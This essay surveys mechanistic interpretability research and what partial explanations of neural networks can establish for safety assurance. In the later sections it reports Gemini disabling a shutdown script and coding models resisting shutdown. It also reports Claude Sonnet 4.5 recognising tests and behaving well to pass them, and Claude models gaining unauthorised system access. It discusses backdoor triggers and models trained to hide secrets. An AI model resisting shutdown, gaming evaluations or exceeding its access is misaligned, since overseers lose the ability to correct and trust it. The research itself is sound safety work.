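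Most of the other 11 units in the trained network are densely connected, and ARC cannot match them to units in its own version. It also has no way to handle the approximation errors, which grow as the units become more complex. So ARC can describe part of the method, but it cannot calculate the network's 95.3 per cent accuracy from the weights as efficiently as it can estimate that figure by running the network on random examples.

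Readers who worked on the problem have found more structure. One found a formula that closely reproduces the activations of four units from the largest number so far, the second largest so far, and the time since the largest appeared. Another found that removing almost any unit greatly reduces accuracy, which suggests that no small part of the network produces the answer by itself. Both relied heavily on observing the network as it ran, whereas ARC wants the correlations to be deduced from the weights.

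The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to explain. The networks that pick the largest of four numbers have about 19 times as many weights, but their main method is far easier to describe. Random networks show this even more clearly. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a way to calculate a network's average output from its weights without running it. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, or about 330,000 weights, the method was sometimes as accurate as testing on random inputs, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

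But these networks had random weights, not trained ones. With random weights, the activations nearly follow a bell curve, and ARC can track the small deviations from it through the layers. Training can make other, more specific deviations important, and ARC's method does not track those. A network with random weights is almost certainly incompressible, yet in this case its average behaviour is easier to calculate than that of a trained network, which may have a shorter description.

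ARC hopes to give its methods "advice" that points out the structure in a trained network, collected during training as that structure forms. One ARC researcher suggests that for AlphaZero the advice might be a series of programs, from the short but slow training recipe to longer programs that run faster. This is still speculative, and the same researcher writes that the group does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

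### Networks trained to have few connections

Engineers can try to train networks that are easier to analyse, instead of improving the analysis. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In their sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 is not zero. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a unit in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, while the researchers aimed for a few dozen connections per unit.

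Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which a network must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that gave the right continuation a probability of about 86 per cent on average. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation, so it carried no information about the particular input. When sparse and ordinary (dense) networks performed equally well overall, the circuits in the sparse ones were about one-sixteenth the size.

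One task is to close quoted text with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has nine connections and 12 nodes, each a unit or channel that carries a single number. One unit detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the network, an attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. With everything else frozen, this circuit still did the task almost perfectly. Across the tasks, removing only the nodes in a task's circuit severely damaged performance.

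Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two, and Gao and colleagues used their explanation of it to predict mistakes. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the tokens so far. In a simplified example, two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the network should close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two. The network made this mistake, as did dense networks of similar ability. Unmatched brackets in a comment before a simple list caused the opposite mistake. This is stronger evidence than the freezing tests, because the explanation correctly predicted behaviour on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit.

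The explanations still cover very little of what these networks do. Gao and colleagues interpreted circuits by hand for only three of the 20 tasks, chosen because their circuits looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Their account of bracket counting covers six channels, which have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and leaves out another 59 channels and units with 1,217 more connections. OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of the networks' computation remain uninterpreted. Freezing nodes at their average is also an imperfect test of faithfulness. Gao and colleagues think full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing, in which researchers swap in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies the swap should make no difference.

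Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense networks of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a given total number of weights, making more of them zero gives smaller circuits but worse performance. Larger networks with the same number of nonzero weights have smaller circuits and perform better, but Gao and colleagues have not been able to keep networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse networks are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones.

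Gao and colleagues therefore also tried using a sparse network to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse network together with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They then changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense network, which became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A similar change in another task had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary, and the researchers acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

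### Taking apart the weights of a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues worked directly on a dense network, a four-layer language model with 67 million weights that they trained on general text. They decomposed 24 of its matrices, which contain about 28 million of the weights, and left out the parts that convert tokens into activations and activations back into tokens.

Bushnaq and colleagues split each matrix into simple pieces that add up to roughly the original, with a correction term for the difference. Each piece responds to one pattern in its input activations and adds some amount of one pattern to its output activations. For example, a piece with the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8) turns the activations x and y into 3x + 4y times the pattern (1, 2). A second network predicts how necessary each piece is for each token. The researchers then weaken or remove the pieces it predicts are unnecessary,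 sometimes at random and sometimes in the combination that a computer search finds most damaging. They train the pieces and the second network so that these changes affect the model's output as little as possible.

About 10,000 pieces were in use, and the model needs an average of 205 of them for each token. Many have a recognisable role. One piece responds to the word "it" and another to forms of the verb "to be", and together they detect phrases such as "it is". When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original number, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. This suggests that the pieces reflect something about the model and not just the number available.

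Each piece consists of 1,536 to 3,840 numbers, so all 10,000 pieces contain about 15 to 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million weights in the original matrices. The description is much shorter for a single token, since 205 pieces contain only about 1 to 3 per cent as many numbers as the matrices. A person could also read a ten-word label for every piece. The labels would total about 100,000 words and take less than seven hours to read, but they would not be enough to calculate the model's output.

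Bushnaq and colleagues measure how much performance the pieces preserve using the model's loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. They also report how much of its training computation the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Pieces in place | Loss | Typical probability of the actual next token | Equivalent share of training |
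|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 6.7% | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 6.6% | 82% |
| Unnecessary pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 5.8% | 27% |
| Only the necessary pieces | 2.94 to 3.02 | 4.9 to 5.3% | 8 to 12% |

The loss in the last row seems small by one measure and large by another. The typical probability falls by only about a quarter, but the original model had reached the same loss after about a tenth of its training, because most of the computation in training goes into small late improvements. Both figures measure how well the selected pieces work when we run them, not how much of the model researchers understand, since we could run the pieces without knowing what any of them does.

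The supposedly unnecessary pieces can also matter in combination. In a computer search for the most damaging way to weaken them, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reduced model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 after 20 steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. As in the compact proofs, small effects that are harmless in ordinary use can do great damage in the worst case. Bushnaq and colleagues think their pieces should withstand such searches better, but that requiring complete resistance would be too strict, because a search can exploit faint interference between parts that hardly matter in normal use. They do not know how much resistance is needed to safely combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the whole model.

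To test whether they could use their understanding, the researchers edited one piece by hand so that the model completed emoticons with the letter "o". The edit worked, although they had picked an example that looked easy. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same behavior with fewer side effects.

The greatest gap is in explaining how the pieces work together. Bushnaq and colleagues drew diagrams showing how strongly each piece influenced others on a particular input, and used them to study a few behaviours, such as closing brackets and choosing between "his" and "her". But the diagrams don't include the rule by which one piece's output depends on the others, so nobody can calculate the model's answer from them alone. The researchers say that their explanations of the model's behaviour are incomplete.

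### What each study counts as complete

The main difference between these standards is in what researchers do with the parts they have not explained.

| Study | Weights in the network | Treatment of the unexplained parts | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | About 8,300 | Assume the worst | All possible inputs |
| ARC | 10 to 432 | Estimate their typical effect from the weights | Random numbers |
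| Gao and colleagues | Up to tens of millions that are not zero | Freeze them at their average | One simple task at a time |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | 67 million | Weaken or remove them, at random or by a damaging search | Ordinary text |

A result that passes one test may fail another. By Gao and colleagues' standard, the circuit for quotation marks is explained, because it is small, necessary and sufficient, and people can follow it. It would not yet pass ARC's test, which requires calculating from the weights how often the circuit is right. ARC counts its own account of the 432-weight network as a failure, although the account identifies the roles of five of the 16 units, a larger share than anyone has explained in the sparse networks or the language model.

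The standards also test for different things. A proof that checks every input gives a perfect guarantee but explains nothing, so Gross and colleagues consider a proof's length as well as its result. Surprise accounting rules out brute force for all but the smallest networks, but an explanation that passes it might still be hard for a person to follow. ARC acknowledges this by calling its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability".

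The results for the largest models are much weaker. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an older experiment on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Researchers replaced the activations of a single layer with a sparse autoencoder's approximation, built from a dictionary of 16 million patterns, and the altered model performed only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent as much computation. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, applies the organisation's stricter standard to a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6. By that standard, none of the model's mathematical ability has been explained, because anyone can measure how often it solves randomly generated problems, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing how the model works.

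Christiano thinks it very likely that large networks differ from other computations only in being more complex, and that an explanation of GPT-5.6 is possible in principle. He is less confident that people can find one. ARC is betting that finding an explanation of a behaviour is not much harder than finding the behaviour through training, and Christiano thinks this is less than 50 per cent likely. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

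## What a partial description can establish

Nobody has completely explained a network anywhere near the size of a current language model, so anyone studying one has to work with partial descriptions. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that accounts built up from a network's smallest parts will be either too long for people to grasp or too crude to keep anyone safe. A partial description can still show why a model gave a certain answer, but it is much harder to show that the model will never do something dangerous.

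### From terabytes to a kilobyte

Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument has four steps:

- The abilities of an advanced AI model are in its weights, which fill terabytes.
- People can work only with an explanation they can grasp, ideally one that fits in short-term memory. That means less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph.
- If so short a text could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could probably make the model far smaller and more efficient, and would never have needed such a complex system.
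- A shorter account can keep the main features, but it loses the rare cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and these are often where the risk lies.

The claim about size is roughly right for the largest language models, which take up many gigabytes even when compressed, but the limit of a kilobyte is much too strict. A kilobyte holds about 170 words, and people can understand much longer explanations, such as a book of 100,000 words, which takes up about 600 kilobytes. One text doesn't have to explain everything, either. A million explanations of a kilobyte each would fill a gigabyte, and a reader could look up the few she needed, as in an encyclopaedia. It would be harder for her to know whether the collection left out anything important.

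A short explanation of a model shows that the model is needlessly large only if the explanation determines everything the model does. A computer could then run the explanation instead of the model. Suzuki and Wang's quadrilemma is a formal version of this idea. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote an informal version from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago".

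A network's large size doesn't prove that it has no short, complete explanation. Such an explanation might exist but be too slow to replace the network, like the short recipe for a Go network. Some networks are also larger than they need to be, since researchers can prune them heavily with no loss of accuracy. Most useful explanations are partial and couldn't replace the model anyway. For example, "It refused because the question mentioned explosives" may be true of a chatbot, but it doesn't contain enough information to build one.

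The point about rare cases is the most serious. If a one-page account correctly predicts a model's behaviour for 99.9 per cent of requests, and the model handles a billion requests a day, the account is wrong about a million of them each day. An attacker will look for those requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott give examples of explanations that failed in this way. In 2021, researchers looked for the sentences that most strongly activated one unit of the language model BERT and found a convincing pattern, but it disappeared when they tried another collection of text. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding a group of units that seemed to carry out one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. Those units performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly, so other parts of the model must have been involved.

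However, a description that leaves out nearly everything can still be right about every rare case if it gives a limit. For example, if a unit has weights 2 and −1, turns negative sums into zero, and receives two inputs between 0 and 10, its activation never exceeds 20. Gross and colleagues found that such limits are hard to use for networks, because the worst case is usually far from anything that happens.

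Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record, calling its returns "roughly nonexistent". *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* disagrees and lists improvements that came from studying networks' insides. In 2013, for example, a new method of tracing what a network responds to helped Zeiler and Fergus find the best image classifier of its time. Such cases show that partial understanding can be useful, but they don't make a complete explanation more likely.

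### Describing a network as we describe a gas

Meteorologists study the atmosphere without following every molecule, and Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend that AI researchers likewise start from a network's higher-level properties. The theory of gases is a well-known success of this approach. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and listing their positions and velocities would take six numbers for each. But we don't need any of those numbers to predict that heating the air in a sealed jar from 300 to 330 kelvin will raise its pressure by 10 per cent.

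The summary works because pressure is the total effect of an enormous number of similar impacts, so the irregularities average out. Exchanging any two molecules of the same kind would change nothing. Each molecule also collides billions of times a second and quickly loses any trace of its earlier motion. Brain cells are probably not like this, as Lillicrap and Kording pointed out, and a trained network's weights are not interchangeable either. With inputs of 3 and 4, the unit with weights 2 and −1 has an activation of 2, but exchanging the weights changes it to 5. Networks with random weights are more like a gas, which is why ARC could calculate their average behaviour with so little computation.

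Lillicrap and Kording raise a separate obstacle, based on irregular facts about the world, but it rules out only a short summary that does the network's job. A short summary could still answer a few questions about the network, just as we can use the pressure of a gas to predict whether its jar will burst, but not where any molecule will go.

Park (2022), in *The limited upside of interpretability*, reaches a similar position by comparing AI systems to ecosystems. Ecologists may be able to predict roughly which species will make up a forest, but not which tree will fill a particular gap. Averages work less well for many ecosystems than for a gas, because these ecosystems have too few parts and depend too much on local events. Some are also computationally irreducible, meaning that no simplified model can skip the intermediate steps and still predict the outcome. Park thinks very advanced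 AI systems will probably be irreducible too, and that coarse models of them will be reliable only about a narrow range of things. Fisher's principle, a well-known coarse model in biology, predicts that most sexually reproducing species will have about as many male offspring as female, but it predicts almost nothing else about them.

A reader called Erik replied that a narrow prediction may be the one we need. Nobody can predict AlphaZero's moves without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Researchers might find that a model checks whether it is still in a test environment, and that changing the result of this check completely changes its behaviour. They would know something important even if they couldn't predict its actions in detail. Park's argument gives no reason to think this is impossible, since it rests on an analogy with ecosystems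 and concerns detailed predictions. But coarse predictions also have exceptions. People could safely predict that KataGo, the open-source Go program, would win until researchers trained opponents specifically to beat it, and those opponents regularly did.

Hendrycks and Hiscott favour a high-level method called representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many units. Suppose three activations are 2, 5 and 1 when a model follows an instruction to be honest, and 2, 1 and 4 when it follows an instruction to lie. The difference between the two lists is 0, 4 and −3. Researchers can add a multiple of this difference, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model answers other questions, and see whether it becomes more honest. A real vector has thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that researchers have used such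 methods to make models more honest and more resistant to attack.

Advocates of representation engineering argue that a network's organisation matters more than its individual parts, because models often keep the same overall behaviour after researchers remove entire layers. That is a good reason to study patterns that many units share. But a steering vector is also a partial description, and one derived from a few pairs of prompts may fail on unusual prompts. The objection that partial descriptions can miss rare cases therefore applies to representation engineering as much as to circuits.

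### Questions that part of the network can answer

To find out what caused a particular output, we can change something and run the model again. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025), by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, describes such an investigation. The model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was solving a series of mathematics problems and had been warned in its instructions that if it asked for the next problem, it would be shut down before it finished. It could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did.

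This looked like an attempt at self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that the model was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to state that shutdown took absolute priority, the model complied every time. They did not need to look at the weights. But the explanation applies only to this case, and another group found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

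A partial description can also show that a model represents a certain fact. Researchers supervised by the same team found patterns of activation that appeared when a model had information about the person or thing in a question. By changing these patterns, they could make the model invent answers to questions it would otherwise have declined, or decline questions it could have answered. One such pattern is enough to show that the model represents the difference between familiar and unfamiliar names, whatever the rest of the network does. Failing to find a pattern would be much weaker evidence that the model lacks the information, which might be somewhere else or in another form.

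We can estimate how often a model fails without knowing anything about its interior. If it failed on one request in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 randomly chosen requests would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So 3,000 tests without a failure are fairly strong evidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, whether the model has a thousand weights or a trillion. But this holds only if the tests resemble the requests the model will receive in use, and if it behaves the same way in use as it did in the tests.

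Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic tested in 2025, did not meet the last condition. In Anthropic's existing tests, its rate of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with its developers' intentions, had unexpectedly fallen to zero. Nanda and colleagues explain that the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of prompts to make a steering vector for this recognition. When they subtracted the vector from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

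The researchers understood very little of the network, but they corrected a seriously misleading measurement. Nanda and colleagues point out that the vector might itself contain something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the behaviour instead of revealing it. They don't think this happened, but a more complete explanation would help to rule out this kind of mistake.

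### Understanding the world through a model

People often study a network to learn about something else. A hospital, for example, might use one only to find out why some patients develop diabetes. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan distinguishes understanding how a model works from using it to understand a phenomenon, and argues that people can do the second even when they can't see how the model works.

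Sullivan begins with a model by the economist Thomas Schelling. Two kinds of coin lie on a board with some empty squares. If more than 70 per cent of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square. After enough moves the board is segregated, even though a coin stays put when as few as 30 per cent of its neighbours are its own kind. We don't have to follow every coin to see how mild preferences could divide a city. But to learn whether they actually do, we need evidence about how people choose their homes. Limited evidence of this kind appeared years later. Sullivan uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is meant to explain.

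Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- One network identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know a great deal about how the appearance of a mole relates to cancer, so any new patterns it picks out can add to their understanding.
- Deep Patient predicts 78 medical conditions from patients' records. It had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for it at routine check-ups. This suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, and not only the development of disease.
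- The last network guesses from dating-site photographs whether someone is gay or straight. Its makers took its accuracy as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. But the network also picked up grooming habits and conventions for profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones.

Sullivan is right that opacity can't explain why we learn more from one of the three networks than from another, since all three are equally hard to see into. But we still have to find out which features a network uses. For this Sullivan relies partly on saliency maps, which highlight the areas of an image that most affected the output. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2020 study in which the maps hardly changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values, so such maps may reveal little about what a network has learned. Clinical trials and other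 evidence from outside the network don't have this weakness.

### Showing that something never happens

A single example proves that a model does something dangerous on some input. To prove that no such input exists, we have to cover every input and every part of the network that could contribute to the behaviour.

Suppose a model is helpful and harmless unless its input contains one particular sequence of ten tokens, in which case it sends the user's files to an attacker. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences. A billion tests with random sequences would have one chance in 10⁴¹ of including the right one. From the tests we could correctly conclude that failures are extremely rare, but an attacker who knows the sequence could still cause one by getting it into the input.

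Explaining most of the network doesn't solve the problem either. Specifying ten tokens takes about 166 bits. If researchers had explained 99 per cent of a trillion weights, the other 10 billion could store about 60 million such sequences, even at one bit per weight. The network would need more weights to detect a sequence and act on it, but there would be plenty of room. Explaining 99 per cent of the weights would probably be more than enough to explain most individual answers, though.

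In the comments on a post about interpretability, a mathematician asked whether researchers might find explanations for many small regions of the data but none for the whole. Those explanations would be enough to show that a danger is absent if the regions together included every possible input and each explanation ruled out the danger in its own region. However, the number of regions can grow exponentially with the length of the input, as it does for ARC's small networks.

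It can be easier to restrict what the model is able to do. If a program discards everything a model produces except one of ten labels, and the model has no other connection to the outside, the model can't send anyone's files, whatever its weights contain. An engineer can establish this by checking the program and the connections, which covers every route to the harm without requiring an explanation of the network. Park favours simple safety plans like this, such as limiting the actions available to a system, though he notes that they also make the system less useful.

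Such a restriction has to work in practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online.

Anthropic's search for these cases also shows how a claim that something is absent depends on what was searched. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The scan had missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that this search flagged. It found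 the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is much better evidence than the first scan that there were no others, but the search could still have missed an incident that left none of these signs or that Claude misjudged. The transcripts were also a finite record of past events, which a computer could search in full, whereas no such record exists of what a model would do with inputs it has not yet received.

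### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Researchers disagree about whether to keep aiming for a complete explanation. Leo Gao, who also worked on the sparse networks, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they should. Gao compares two ways of finding a fault in a program. A programmer can print a few values while the program runs and guess from them what went wrong, or she can use a debugger, a tool that pauses the program and lets her inspect its state. Each printed value gives her a little information, which may be misleading, whereas the debugger can show her at once that several of her assumptions were false.

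Testing a model from outside is like debugging a program by printing its values. Gao thinks looking inside matters most when different explanations predict the same outward behaviour, such as when a model pursuing hidden aims acts exactly like one that isn't. Gao also expects methods to keep working longer if we know why they work. Someone who fixes software by changing settings at random until it runs doesn't know when it will fail again.

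Gao concedes that complete understanding "might not even be possible" and that nobody has a rigorous definition of it. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures, so researchers use weaker ones and gradually raise the standard. Gao's next goal is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018. Lessons from it might help researchers with larger models.

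One commenter replied that the goal is unattainable if it means that a person could answer any question about the system without handing the work to another system, because AI systems inherit much of reality's detail and no person can hold it all. The commenter then considered a weaker goal, in which a person has plenty of time to take in only the detail relevant to one question. To be certain of the answer, the person would still have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the network invalidates it, which again requires all the detail.

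An answer that is merely well supported might be possible, but the commenter had become less hopeful about that too. When researchers remove one part of a network, other parts often compensate, which is called self-repair. Some attention heads also work against the answer that the rest of the network is producing. Both effects make it hard to tell what a part contributes. The commenter also saw little reason to keep calling the work ambitious if researchers settle for well-supported answers.

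Hidden structure in the undescribed parts of a network can undermine a claim that something is absent, but it is less of a problem for other questions. When the DeepMind team changed the prompt about shutdown and ran Gemini again, they tested the whole network, including the parts nobody had explained. If hidden structure had prevented the change from working, they would have seen the result. Hidden structure could still make our conclusions about untried inputs wrong. That is a serious limit, but we can still answer many questions about particular outputs reliably.

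Nanda and colleagues argue for a less ambitious goal than complete reverse-engineering. Their team used to pursue complete reverse-engineering but was disappointed by its own progress and that of others. Sparse autoencoders, the dictionaries of activation patterns, leave substantial errors that show no sign of going away. Self-repair obscures the results of experiments. Models now use tools and work through long chains of steps, which complicates their procedures, and networks designed to be interpretable show no sign of becoming cheap enough to compete with the best models.

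They think networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of "increasingly messy and arcane heuristics" that also affect performance. The field's successes have come from the legible structure. They are willing to ignore the rest, or to put limits on its effects, even if their understanding is always incomplete. They accept that this is giving up in a strict sense, but their main aim is for very capable AI to turn out well, and they don't believe that this requires a complete explanation.

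Nanda and colleagues judge research by whether it helps with a concrete task, rather than by how complete a description it gives. For example, one team trained a hidden goal into a model, and other researchers tried to discover the goal without being told what it was. Tests like this can show that an attractive idea doesn't work. Nanda and colleagues had expected detectors built from sparse autoencoders to work better than others on unfamiliar data, but for the most part they did not. With Sonnet 4.5, the steering vector from one pair of prompts did better than sparse autoencoders, despite the years of work that had gone into developing them.

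Introducing an interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin reports his view that the most ambitious vision of interpretability research is "probably dead", and that no single method will guarantee that an AI system is safe. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* makes a related point about people who want to look inside models because a deceptive one could fake its outward behaviour. They see the flaws of outside tests clearly, but assume that interpretability has no equally serious flaws.

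Another commenter on Gao's post defends the ambitious goal by pointing to a limit of partial methods. If developers train a model until a signal of bad behaviour disappears, the model may just be hiding the signal. With a better understanding, developers could find and correct the cause, and the model might be less able to evade them. This is a good reason to continue the ambitious research, but not evidence that it will succeed in time. The two sides disagree more about goals than methods, since the commenter who called complete understanding unattainable likes most of the ambitious projects and wants them to continue.

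The Sonnet 4.5 result supports the pragmatic position, because a very incomplete understanding was enough to expose behaviour that the usual tests had missed. It also illustrates Gao's worry, because the experiment could reveal misbehaviour that depended on the model recognising tests but could not rule out other hidden misbehaviour.

### What assurance rests on in 2026

Developers already have to make claims about what is absent from models they can't explain. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states that unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. It bases this mainly on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of how Anthropic trained these models, and an assessment of their behaviour. The report also argues that the models are unlikely to have strong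 abilities to act covertly, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if something were wrong. None of this is a complete explanation of a model. Anthropic lists possible errors, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that some misalignment may appear only in circumstances that are hard to find.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident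 that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

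An argument from limited ability works much like cutting off a model's internet connection. If a model cannot carry out a catastrophic plan, it will not do so on any input, and nobody needs to know what the unexplained weights contain. But a model might hide some of its abilities during tests, and its successor may have abilities that it lacks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared in November and drew on much more non-public information, covers the danger that AI systems will speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

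## Descriptions written and read by machines

A computer may need less than an hour to read a description that would take a person thousands of years. If machines could also write the description and answer people's questions from it, its length would matter much less. People would still need a way to check the answers, and someone who relies on them may not understand the system.

### One sentence for each unit

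OpenAI tried to use GPT-4 to describe every unit of GPT-2, a much smaller language model from 2019 (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*). For each unit, GPT-4 first received passages of text with the unit's activation on each token, and wrote a short explanation of what made the unit active. It then received only the explanation and some text, and predicted the activation on each token. The closer the predictions were to the real activations, the higher the explanation scored.

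Suppose the explanation is "words about weather" and the text is "heavy rain fell on Paris". If the real activations are 2, 9, 3, 0 and 0, a prediction of 1, 8, 2, 0 and 0 scores high, and a prediction of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 9 scores low. The score has to measure whether the predicted activity rises and falls with the real activity. If it only counted correct predictions, the explanation "never active" would be 99.9 per cent right for a unit that is inactive on 999 tokens in 1,000.

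OpenAI published explanations of all 307,200 units but acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly. According to its summary of the study, GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did. Scores improved when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its explanations, and when a more capable model wrote the explanations. Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4, so the low scores of 2023 are mainly of historical interest. But a more capable model can't improve the explanation if a unit contributes to many unrelated concepts and has no short description.

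An explanation can also score well when the unit it describes has no effect on what the model writes. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested whether the units GPT-4 had explained were active on all the texts that referred to the proposed concept and on no others, and whether changing a unit's activation affected how the model handled that concept. Even the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and the units they described had little or no causal effect. A unit can be active whenever the weather comes up without influencing what the model writes about it, much as some transistors in the 6502 chip switched in step with the brightness of a pixel they did not control.

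Researchers now more often describe features, which are patterns of activation across many units. Suppose a model has ten million features and a machine writes 20 words about each. The catalogue would be 200 million words long. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 1.5 years to finish it and would not remember much of it. As plain text it would take up 1.2 gigabytes, which a computer can search in about a second.

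Such a catalogue lists when each feature is active but not how the features affect one another. If each of the ten million features affected 100 others, and each effect took 20 words to describe, the interactions would add 20 billion words, which would take about 150 years to read without stopping. Even this estimate may be too low, because ten million features form about 50 trillion pairs and one feature's effect on another can vary with the input.

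### Asking one model about another's activations

A newer method does without the catalogue and trains a copy of the model under study to answer questions about activations directly. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) calls this copy an activation oracle. Researchers run the original model on a text, such as a film review, and save the activations from one of its layers. They then give the oracle a prompt with a placeholder for each saved list of activations, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

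After the oracle's second layer, the program rescales each saved list to the same geometric length as the oracle's own activations at the matching placeholder, then adds the two. For example, if the oracle's activations are (3, 4), their length is 5. The program rescales a saved list of (0, 20) to (0, 5), and the sum is (3, 9). The oracle therefore receives the direction of the saved activations but not their original length.

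Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples. Some were questions about the instructions the original model had received, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after those that produced the activations. Researchers can generate examples of this last kind from any text without writing questions. For a model with 8 billion weights, training took only ten hours on one graphics processor.

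Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One set of 20 models gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without writing it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of examining a model's interior. Other models followed an encoded instruction that they would not reveal. The oracle scored 59 per cent on these, compared with 52 per cent. Karvonen and colleagues also compared the oracles with methods that use only prompts, such as having the model continue a message that begins "The secret is". The oracles did at least as well as these methods on two of the three secret-keeping tests.

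Another test used models trained on invented biographies of 100 people. The oracle received activations from a sentence that contained only a person's name, and had to answer questions about that person, such as their favourite food. It was right about 14 per cent of the time for openly available models and 35 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5. Without the extra training, the figure for the open models was about 5 per cent. The models under study answered over 80 per cent of open-ended questions correctly when researchers asked them directly, so the oracles recovered only a small part of the information the models could provide. But the models did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions, so the facts may be hard to find in their activations.

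### Wrong answers and how to catch them

Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often give wrong answers and will answer even with little evidence. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, add that many answers are too vague to be wrong. They also describe text inversion, in which an oracle uses traces in the activations to reconstruct the text that produced them, then answers from that text. The answer may be correct, but anyone who had read the text could have given it, and it reveals nothing more about the model.

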